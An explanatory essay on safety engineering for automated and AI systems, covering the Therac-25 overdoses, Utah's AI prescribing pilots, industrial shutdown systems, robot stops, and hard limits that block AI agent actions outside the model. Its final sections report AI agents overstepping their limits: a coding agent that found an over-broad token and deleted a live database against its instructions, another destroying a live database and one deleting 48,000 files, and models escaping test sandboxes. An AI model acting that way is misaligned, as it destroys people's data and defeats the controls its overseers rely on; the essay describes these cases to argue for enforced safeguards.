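Staff may have hours to respond to a failed pump, but a radiotherapy machine can deliver a fatal dose in under a second. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), aimed a beam of electrons at tumours. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Only 11 of the machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture slides of the same title.

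The machine treated patients in two ways. It could send a weak electron beam, spread out by magnets, straight into the body, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The dangerous combination was the strong beam with no target in front of it.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks made that combination impossible, whatever the software did. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. AECL left these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of which came from older models. The company's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

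In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays where the prescription called for electrons, then corrected the mistake within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction. The screen displayed an electron treatment, but the machine fired at X-ray strength with no target in the beam's path. Engineers call this kind of error a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

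The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The code meant that the dose had been either too high or too low, but the operator's manual did not explain it. The screen also showed a dose much lower than prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The machine treated the event as a minor pause, which the operator could clear with a single key. Operators regularly saw harmless malfunctions and were used to pressing that key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose and died five months later.

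No one could have stopped the first of those two shots by hand. The operator could have prevented the second, but had only a false reading and an unexplained code to judge by. A control that depends on a person's judgement fails when the fault that causes the harm also gives that person false information.

The best evidence that the Therac-25's missing hardware interlocks mattered comes from the older Therac-20. Its software contained the same fault, but the fault only blew fuses because the hardware interlocks kept the beam from firing. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, though it is about as close to one as accident research gets. AECL eventually added an independent hardware circuit to the Therac-25 to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and stopped operators from clearing a dose malfunction with one key.

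Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner also caution that the case was unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as ones that leave out a situation. Failures of learned models often resemble these requirements failures, as with the thermostat that chilled a bedridden tenant's home. The case for interlocks applies to both kinds of failure, because an interlock blocks the dangerous combination whatever its cause.

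Interlocks have their own limits. Leveson warned in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use, which can bring back the shared weakness the backups were meant to remove. Interlocks also work only for dangerous conditions that a device can recognise, such as a missing metal target. No switch can detect that a medicine is wrong for a particular patient.

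### What Utah's three stages control

In Nolla Health's pilot in Utah, software can issue a prescription without a doctor reading its recommendation first, whereas earlier prescribing software offered advice that a doctor could ignore. Adults send photographs of their face and answers to set questions through an app, and the software chooses from treatment plans the company approved in advance. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

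Utah allows the software to order only mild skin treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. The software may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block patients or pass them to a human if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne or a known reason to avoid the treatment.

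Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The published accounts of the three stages differ in their details:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's account | The state's account | What the check can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription | Each prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after issue, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after issue | How long an error lasts |
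| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians audit at least 10% monthly, plus every reported adverse event | Errors that recur across many patients |

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription from reaching a patient. It protects the first 100 patients well, but their results are weak evidence of how safe the software will be for the next 10,000. Even if the software made no serious errors in 100 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about one time in twenty.

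Before the software can leave the first stage, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. But an agreement rate is a poor measure of danger, because four disagreements in a hundred might all be about which of two mild creams to try first, or one might be a skin cancer that the software mistook for a spot. The rule about hard stops is more useful because it covers the errors most likely to do harm. Either figure could also overstate the software's performance if physicians come to rely on it.

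In the second stage, a physician may not see the prescription until the patient has used the cream for a day, or for a week under the state's timetable. That delay is tolerable when the likely harm is sore skin, since a phone call can end the treatment, but it would make the check worthless for insulin.

Sampling in the third stage watches over the software rather than the individual patient. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them unsafe. A random audit of 10% has about a 41% chance of including even one of the five:

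1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Over several months, the audit would probably expose a recurring fault, such as poor results on photographs of darker skin. It would usually miss a single rare error, which would be discovered only if the patient complained. Patients can ask to speak to a physician free of charge at any hour, which helps those who realise something is wrong.

The short list of treatments limits the harm at every stage, and it probably improves safety more than the reviews do. The hard stops are less reliable because they depend on the information the software receives. A rule that excludes pregnant patients works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and says so. Drug Topics (2026) describes a similar gap in Doctronic's pilot, which renews existing prescriptions. The software can't measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist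 can.

### Pausing the software without pausing the treatment

In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event or a critical system failure within 24 hours, which triggers an immediate pause in autonomous prescribing and a return to physician review of every case. This is a better response to a serious failure than an off switch because treatment continues, though more slowly.

That fallback to physician review works only if there are enough physicians. Suppose a renewal service handles 1,000 requests a day and a physician needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day, or more than six physicians on full shifts. If the company has two, the queue grows by more than 600 requests daily. A delay is a nuisance for acne patients, but some heart and blood pressure medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, so patients taking them can wait safely only until their tablets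 run out. The company could move those who are running low to the front of the queue, or renew prescriptions early enough that everyone keeps a few weeks' supply.

The renewal pilots also show why it matters how a regulator counts evidence. Originally, Doctronic's software could move beyond full physician review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the state must still approve the move. Under the old rule, 249 routine renewals of blood pressure tablets and one renewal of a riskier drug would have reached the threshold for both. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

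Some of the pressure for tighter supervision came from doctors. Utah's medical board objected that Doctronic's system would authorise renewals independently. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026), which licenses the state's health workers, replied by defending the safeguards and promising to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The board has since set up a working group on AI that reviews proposals before they are approved.

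### The FDA's discussion paper

Whether federal law allows any of this is a separate question. Sara Gerke, the law professor who questioned whether the state alone could authorise the Nolla pilot, also asked whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch. In August the FDA had published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments on devices using models that produce text or images, but sets no policy. In September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

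The FDA's discussion paper grades risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists its four steps: information that doesn't point to an action, information that does, supervised action and fully autonomous action. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. If the FDA applied these scales to Nolla's software, the software would move from supervised to autonomous action between the first and second stages, while the harm a wrong cream can do would stay the same.

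These are sensible things to measure, but the second scale misses a risk in treatments that must continue. The harm from Tandem's app came from having no output at all, not from a wrong dose that someone relied on. A third measure could record how long the patient can safely go without the software and what takes over after that. An acne patient might manage without it indefinitely, while someone with an insulin pump might have a few hours before needing a syringe.

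The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for strong monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This approach suits products whose harm is slow and reversible. For example, a weekly review can catch a run of poor acne prescriptions before anyone is badly hurt. With a machine like the Therac-25, monitoring after release would have detected the problem only after patients had been injured.

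Many of these devices will depend on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it at any time. Under the FDA's approach, the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product. The agency asked what contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. Tandem's recall illustrates the risk, since a routine update to a supporting program stopped treatment. Model developers could also voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA for device makers to cite in their own applications.

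Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which software counts as a device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the scales fit the three existing classes of medical device. It also notes that the paper raises the special risks of agents without proposing separate rules for them.

### Developers or doctors

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the agency received more than 500 comments. They gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales in principle but asked for refinements, and warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals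 wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

The providers' argument is sound for errors that only show up across many patients, though they have an obvious interest in that answer. If software gives one patient in a thousand the wrong dose, a doctor who uses it for 500 patients a year will see the error about once every two years, and may dismiss it as chance. A developer with records from a million patients could find a thousand cases. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software patients use directly may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

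The argument is weaker for errors that arise at the bedside. A developer can't know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, or that a hospital has connected the software to an outdated list of allergies. A doctor who bore no responsibility would also have less reason to check.

Utah divides the responsibility between physicians and the company. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the software's outputs. This gives an injured patient someone to pursue a claim against. But by the third stage, the physician named on a prescription may never have seen it, and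 so could hardly have prevented an error in it.

The operator in Tyler was likewise the last person to act and had the least accurate information. Punishing that operator would not have made the next treatment safer. Assigning responsibility improves safety more when it falls on whoever could have noticed and stopped the particular error. The doctor would then be responsible for approving a drug despite an allergy on the patient's chart, the hospital for a faulty connection to its records, and the developer for a hard stop that failed or an untested update.

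The FDA has not chosen between these positions. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, but Covington warns that formal policy could still be several years away.

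## Manufacturing: machines, processes and independent protection

A chemical plant usually has two control systems. The process control system continuously adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep the product within its specification. The safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit, and it then brings the plant to a safe state. AI-driven software has begun to take over parts of process control, but the safety function is much harder to hand over.

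### Separating operation from shutdown

A reactor might normally run at 80 degrees and become dangerous above 110. Its control system reads a thermometer and adjusts a steam valve. The shutdown system has its own thermometer, small computer and valve on the steam pipe. If its thermometer reaches 100 degrees, the shutdown system cuts the current to its valve and a spring pushes the valve shut. The spring also shuts the valve in a power cut. The control system cannot change the 100-degree limit or hold the shutdown valve open.

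Staff often change the control system to make a new product or use a cheaper recipe, but they can leave the shutdown system unchanged for years. The shutdown system is simple enough to test thoroughly and, like an interlock, works whatever the cause of the danger.

Protection has to be independent in practice and set up to work, as the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005 showed. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. Its alarms were set at several levels, but they all relied on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but its lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the people who installed and ran the switch did not understand this. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

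### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and two scales:

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
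|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's shutdown valve belongs on the first scale, and a robot's speed limit belongs on the second because it applies throughout the shift. Each level also comes with rules for design and testing, because a failure rate describes worn valves better than it describes software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, explains that functional safety first focused on random hardware failures. As software took over safety functions, the focus shifted to systematic failures, which people introduce during design and which recur until the design is changed.

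A SIL describes the protection, not the whole plant. If the reactor overheats once in ten years and the shutdown fails once in 100 demands, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller then saves energy by running closer to the limit, and the reactor overheats once a year as a result, the accident rate rises to about once in 100 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged.

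### Two layers with a shared cause

Plants often add a second layer of protection, such as a system that floods the reactor with cold liquid if the steam valve fails to close. If each layer fails once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000, which would be in the SIL 3 band. If 10% of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, the chance becomes

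0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about once in 1,000, which is only in the SIL 2 band. More than nine-tenths of that figure comes from the shared cause, so buying better valves would hardly improve it.

A shared sensor is even worse. Suppose both layers read the same thermometer, which fails once in 200 demands, and the rest of each layer also fails once in 200. Each layer still fails about once in 100 demands, so a test of either one would find nothing unusual. But both fail together about once in 200 demands, because a broken thermometer disables both. The second layer therefore only halves the failure rate, while an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100.

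If the control and shutdown systems share a thermometer, even this calculation is too optimistic. A thermometer that reads 25 degrees too low shows 80 degrees when the reactor is at 105, so the control system keeps heating and the shutdown system does not detect the overheating. Because the same fault both causes the emergency and hides it, the shutdown system will fail on nearly every demand of this kind, however good its average record.

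Some plants use AI models to estimate quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, such as the purity of a liquid, from temperatures and pressures. If the controller and the shutdown system use the same estimate, both depend on the model as they would on a shared sensor.

Using two models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists ways to make redundant AI components differ, including separate development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. These measures are sensible, but two teams may still train on records from the same plant, and a rare condition missing from those records will be new to both models. A mechanical pressure switch avoids this problem because it does not depend on training data.

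### AI control of a distillation column

Machine-learned control was tested in a real plant several years ago. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* describes a trial by the Japanese automation supplier Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR. AI ran a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Such a column separates a liquid mixture by heating it so that the substances that boil most easily rise to the top.

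Most industrial controllers use a formula called PID, which sets a valve according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Yokogawa (2022) reported that neither PID nor more advanced conventional methods could handle these operations, so staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The AI took over that job using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. Yokogawa had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, according to the company's *“A world's first” is now routine*.

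Yokogawa announced the trial as the first time AI had run a chemical plant autonomously, but the AI controlled only one column. Columns of this kind normally have relief valves that a learned controller cannot override, because a spring holds each valve shut until the pressure lifts it.

The AI went on to control the column for almost a year. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023. Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI* calls this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Yokogawa later described such operation as "now routine".

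Yokogawa concluded from the trial that reinforcement learning can be safely applied in an actual plant. The customer's decision to keep the software is good evidence that it runs this column well, but weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors, because a faultless year is less than 9,000 hours and even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A controller with independent protection doesn't have to meet that standard, which makes it reasonable to use one that nobody can fully verify. A more informative safety comparison would be how often the column approached its shutdown limits under the AI and under the staff it replaced.

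### How robots stop

Industrial robots also separate operation from protection, on a smaller scale. One controller plans the arm's movements, while a safety controller monitors the arm's speed and position and stops it if either passes a limit. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, whereas a protective stop is usually automatic, for example when someone steps through a light curtain.

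The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. The new edition sets out the required safety functions in more detail and incorporates ISO's previously separate guidance on people working beside robots. It also treats collaboration as a feature of the application rather than of the robot, a useful correction because even a low-force arm can cut someone if it is holding a blade.

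One way to protect a worker is to stop the arm before the two come into contact. Suppose a scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person and trigger the stop, and the arm, moving towards them at 1 metre per second, takes another 0.3 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while it brakes. The person and the arm must therefore be at least 0.89 metres apart when detection begins, plus a margin for measurement errors.

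At 2 metres per second, the same brakes need 0.6 seconds to stop the arm, and the distance grows to 1.92 metres. A learned model that chooses the arm's speed therefore also changes how much room people need. Engineers should calculate the distance from the highest speed that the safety controller permits, whatever speed the model usually chooses.

The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. Halving the speed of a robot arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so slow arms can often work without a fence. The acceptable force depends on the part of the body, and is lower for the face than for the hand. Trapping a hand against a table is more dangerous than knocking it aside, because the hand can't move away.

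Machine standards define three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes the machine and leaves the power on. Any of the three can leave a robot arm bolted to the floor in a safe state, as long as the arm's brakes engage when the power fails.

### Robots that need power to stand

A walking robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. If the robot is modelled as a pole hinged at the ankles, with all its weight one metre up, a lean of one degree grows to more than ten degrees within a second once the corrections stop. A real robot's knees may fold sooner. A category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, protects people from a runaway robot arm but can therefore drop a heavy walking robot on anyone within about its own height.

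A category 1 stop is better if the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off. But kneeling takes time and needs a working battery, sensors and balance software. If that software is a learned model and the model has failed, the stop depends on the faulty component. A simple fixed sequence could lower a robot standing still on a level floor, but probably not one carrying a crate in mid-stride.

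A factory can avoid the problem physically by putting the robot's upper body on a wheeled base, hanging the robot from a frame during trials, or keeping people further away than it can fall. Each measure limits the robot's ability to work in spaces built for people, which is the reason for buying a humanoid. Work on a separate ISO standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, began in 2025.

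### What a 96% success rate measures

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a 96% success rate for the Mercedes-Benz trials. The rate measures how often the robot completed its task. At 1,000 brackets a shift, it means about 40 failures, and it would be the same whether all 40 were dropped brackets or one was an arm swinging into the aisle. It also would not fall if the robot brushed past a worker's head while placing a bracket successfully.

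A robot's task success and its safety can differ widely. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in. The lower rate does not mean that the robot is far more dangerous when screwing in a bulb. Even a robot that fails at every task can be safe if a locked fence keeps people away from it.

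If 96% had been the success rate of a protective stop, it would have meant one failure in 25 demands, which is within the lowest SIL band. To decide whether people may work beside the robot, a factory manager would need to know how often the stop worked when tested, how far the robot travelled before stopping, and how often it came too close to a person.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a robot model that uses live video to detect its own failures during a task. This monitoring could prevent a lot of scrap, but it would be a poor replacement for a light curtain if it used the same cameras as the model that moves the arm.

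### AI inside safety functions

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function. The levels in this table follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, with examples added:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Deciding whether a shape is a person and stopping the robot |
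| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Reporting that a brake is wearing out |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Helping to design the stop logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that makes the reactor overheat more often |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Scheduling software on an isolated computer |

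The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which might include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer can check. Class II needs those standards plus extra methods. For Class III, the report found no known methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III.

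At level D, a plant may use any class of AI, including a model that keeps learning during operation. At levels A to C, learning has to end before release so that the test results still apply, and there is no accepted route for using Class III AI.

A learned controller kept out of the shutdown system may therefore still not qualify for level D. The reactor controller that runs close to the limit has no part in the shutdown, but it makes the shutdown system act more often, and TR 5469 gives this effect as an example of level C. Engineers could bring the controller nearer to level D by fixing the range of temperatures it may request, so that it can't cause extra shutdowns.

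Level C also includes AI that provides extra protection whose failure is not critical. For example, a factory could keep its light curtain and add a camera model that stops a robot when it detects someone approaching. The model can add stops but cannot cancel any. If it misses a person, the light curtain still works, and if it mistakes a coat for a person, the factory loses a few minutes. The factory gets much of the safety benefit of AI without relying on it, provided that staff don't respond to false stops by switching off both the camera and the curtain.

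TR 5469 offers information and an example classification, not binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part contains requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the successor is needed because existing general safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

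### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will be binding sooner, as the Machinery Regulation entered into force in July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Manufacturers must also set up safety software to store data each time it makes a decision, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, an article from CEMA, the European farm machinery association.

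How much this covers depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Read narrowly, the term covers only components that keep learning after sale, which TR 5469 would not allow in a safety function at all. This reading would exempt a camera model with fixed parameters from the compulsory outside check, although such a model is the more likely product and can also fail to detect a person. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues for a broader reading that could include pre-trained models if they adapt during operation. Intertek sells certification, so it gains from a broad reading, but the narrow one leaves out much of the risk.

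In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

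Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. No warning explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

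The delay may matter less than Ståhl and Romani suggest. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that the AI Act's rules for AI built into products will not apply until 2 August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation's duty to store data should also provide part of the missing record, if the braking software counts as a safety function. Ståhl and Romani's more serious warning is that a narrower definition of "safety component" could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category without reducing the risk to forklift drivers.

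### Advice for industrial control

Security agencies are more cautious than the standards bodies about AI in safety decisions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and partners in six other countries, covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. It advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because such AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

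For ordinary control, CISA and its partners recommend limiting the use of AI to actively run equipment without a human in the loop. They advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network.

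The guidance is voluntary, and its advice on human involvement is hard to reconcile with a column that AI runs by itself for months. Requiring a person to approve every valve movement would remove most of the benefit and might add delay. TR 5469 warns that human supervision can introduce risk, giving the example of a driver who takes over because the automated car seems too careful, without knowing that there is black ice. Human approval makes the most sense for changes that are infrequent and slow to take effect, such as a new temperature range.

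Returning to manual control also requires people who can still run the plant by hand. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. At the JSR column, the AI took over work that had depended on the judgement of experienced staff. Such a plant needs regular shifts under manual control, or its operators will become less able to take over with each year that the AI works well.

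## Limits and stops enforced outside the model

A company can write "never refund more than $200" in the instructions of an agent that pays refunds, and it can also set up the payment service to reject any larger refund from the agent's account. If the model requests a larger refund despite the instruction, the payment service still rejects it. This makes the service's rule a hard limit, like the spring-loaded valve that shuts off steam to an overheating reactor.

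### How far instructions go

Instructions in the prompt reduce policy violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models on office tasks with cooperative users and no attackers. In one task, the user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a colleague, and nothing the agent can see shows that one of the files is only for HR and managers. The models went ahead with 95.3% of the requests that broke company policy. Adding the policy to the prompt cut this to 40.7%.

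An obedient model can still break a rule if it lacks the information needed to follow it. Wu and Gong also built a separate checker that could look up who was allowed to read each file. It was right about 93% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only the content. Since they designed both the checker and the test, a company with untidy records should expect worse results.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available. For an agent, that mechanism is often a gate, a program that checks each tool call before the tool executor runs it.

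A gate can apply fixed rules or consult another model. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a fixed gate decides in microseconds, while a checker model that reread the whole conversation increased running time by 74%. Checker models also make mistakes. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a model trained as a guard let through at least 40% fewer violations than an agent that was given the policy and checked itself, but about 8% still got past the guard.

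A fixed gate returns the same result for the same input, but it can apply only rules that a program can test, such as an amount or a date. It also needs facts from a source other than the agent, because otherwise an agent that wrongly wrote "the customer has agreed" could get through the gate. The gate in *NOMOS* relies on what the tools returned and what the user typed.

Hard limits can have gaps too. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several AI models that escaped the isolated test environments their developers built. One used an internet connection left open by mistake, and others exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

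### Seven ways to contain a mistake

An agent gets access to other systems with a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a key). A narrow token works only for certain files or operations, and an expiring one stops working after a set time, such as an hour. Narrow tokens keep an agent from acting outside its task, but they don't prevent mistakes within it. In sandbox tests reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), all 83 attempts to delete files outside a token's scope failed. However, agents deleted files inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials in which a requester with a valid token misled them.

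Companies often grant far broader credentials than the work needs. Guda and colleagues found this in their own customer-checking system, where access reviews found permissions that no role could justify. The company's process for granting access was designed for employees with job descriptions.

An allowlist is a list of the operations that the tool executor will accept. A refund agent's list might let it look up orders and issue refunds, but not delete a customer's account. Because the executor rejects any operation that isn't on the list, it blocks even actions that the designers didn't foresee. An allowlist doesn't stop the agent from refunding the wrong customer, and it provides little protection if it lets the agent run any command.

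Caps limit the value or number of actions. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *I broke something* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A cap of 20 deletions a minute would have limited the loss to about 40 files in that time. But caps don't help when a single permitted action does all the damage. They also need to cover totals as well as single actions, for the same reason trading limits do.

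Separating test systems from live ones lets an agent experiment without affecting customers. The separation has to be enforced through credentials, because a model can misinterpret a label that reads "test". *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Separation can't protect the live system when the agent's job is to change it.

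For irreversible actions, the executor can wait for a second approval through a channel the agent can't use, such as a code sent to someone's phone. This catches destructive actions that nobody asked for, unless the approver confirms everything without reading it. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, recommends such checkpoints, along with regular audits of whether the approvers are still effective. Some tools have approval built in. Prisma, which makes database software, says that when its tool detects an agent, it refuses the most destructive commands until a human consents. An undetected agent would get past this check.

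Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible. A storage service might mark data as deleted but wait 48 hours before destroying it, so that the owner can cancel the deletion. This works if someone notices the mistake in time. It doesn't suit a share order or an insulin dose, which may be useless or harmful if delayed.

A delay can also confuse whoever gave the command. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on a hosting company's forum, the user meirelon described repeating deletions that had already succeeded, because the data still appeared in the list. An agent might make the same mistake, or look for a more drastic way to delete the data.

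Backups can undo a deletion if the agent's credentials can't reach them. In a 2024 incident that didn't involve AI, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google's copies in another region didn't help, and that a backup with a different company saved the data. No backup can recall a payment or an email, or restore work done since the last copy. Owners also need to practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may not work.

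### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the day after the deletion. He wrote that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in a test environment on Friday 24 April.

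The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and deleted the volume that held the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The agent's instructions had told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

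On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Railway had stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives a different account of the backups in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April confirmation of the recovery. Early reports that the data was permanently lost were therefore wrong, but PocketOS's customers had already spent a weekend without it.

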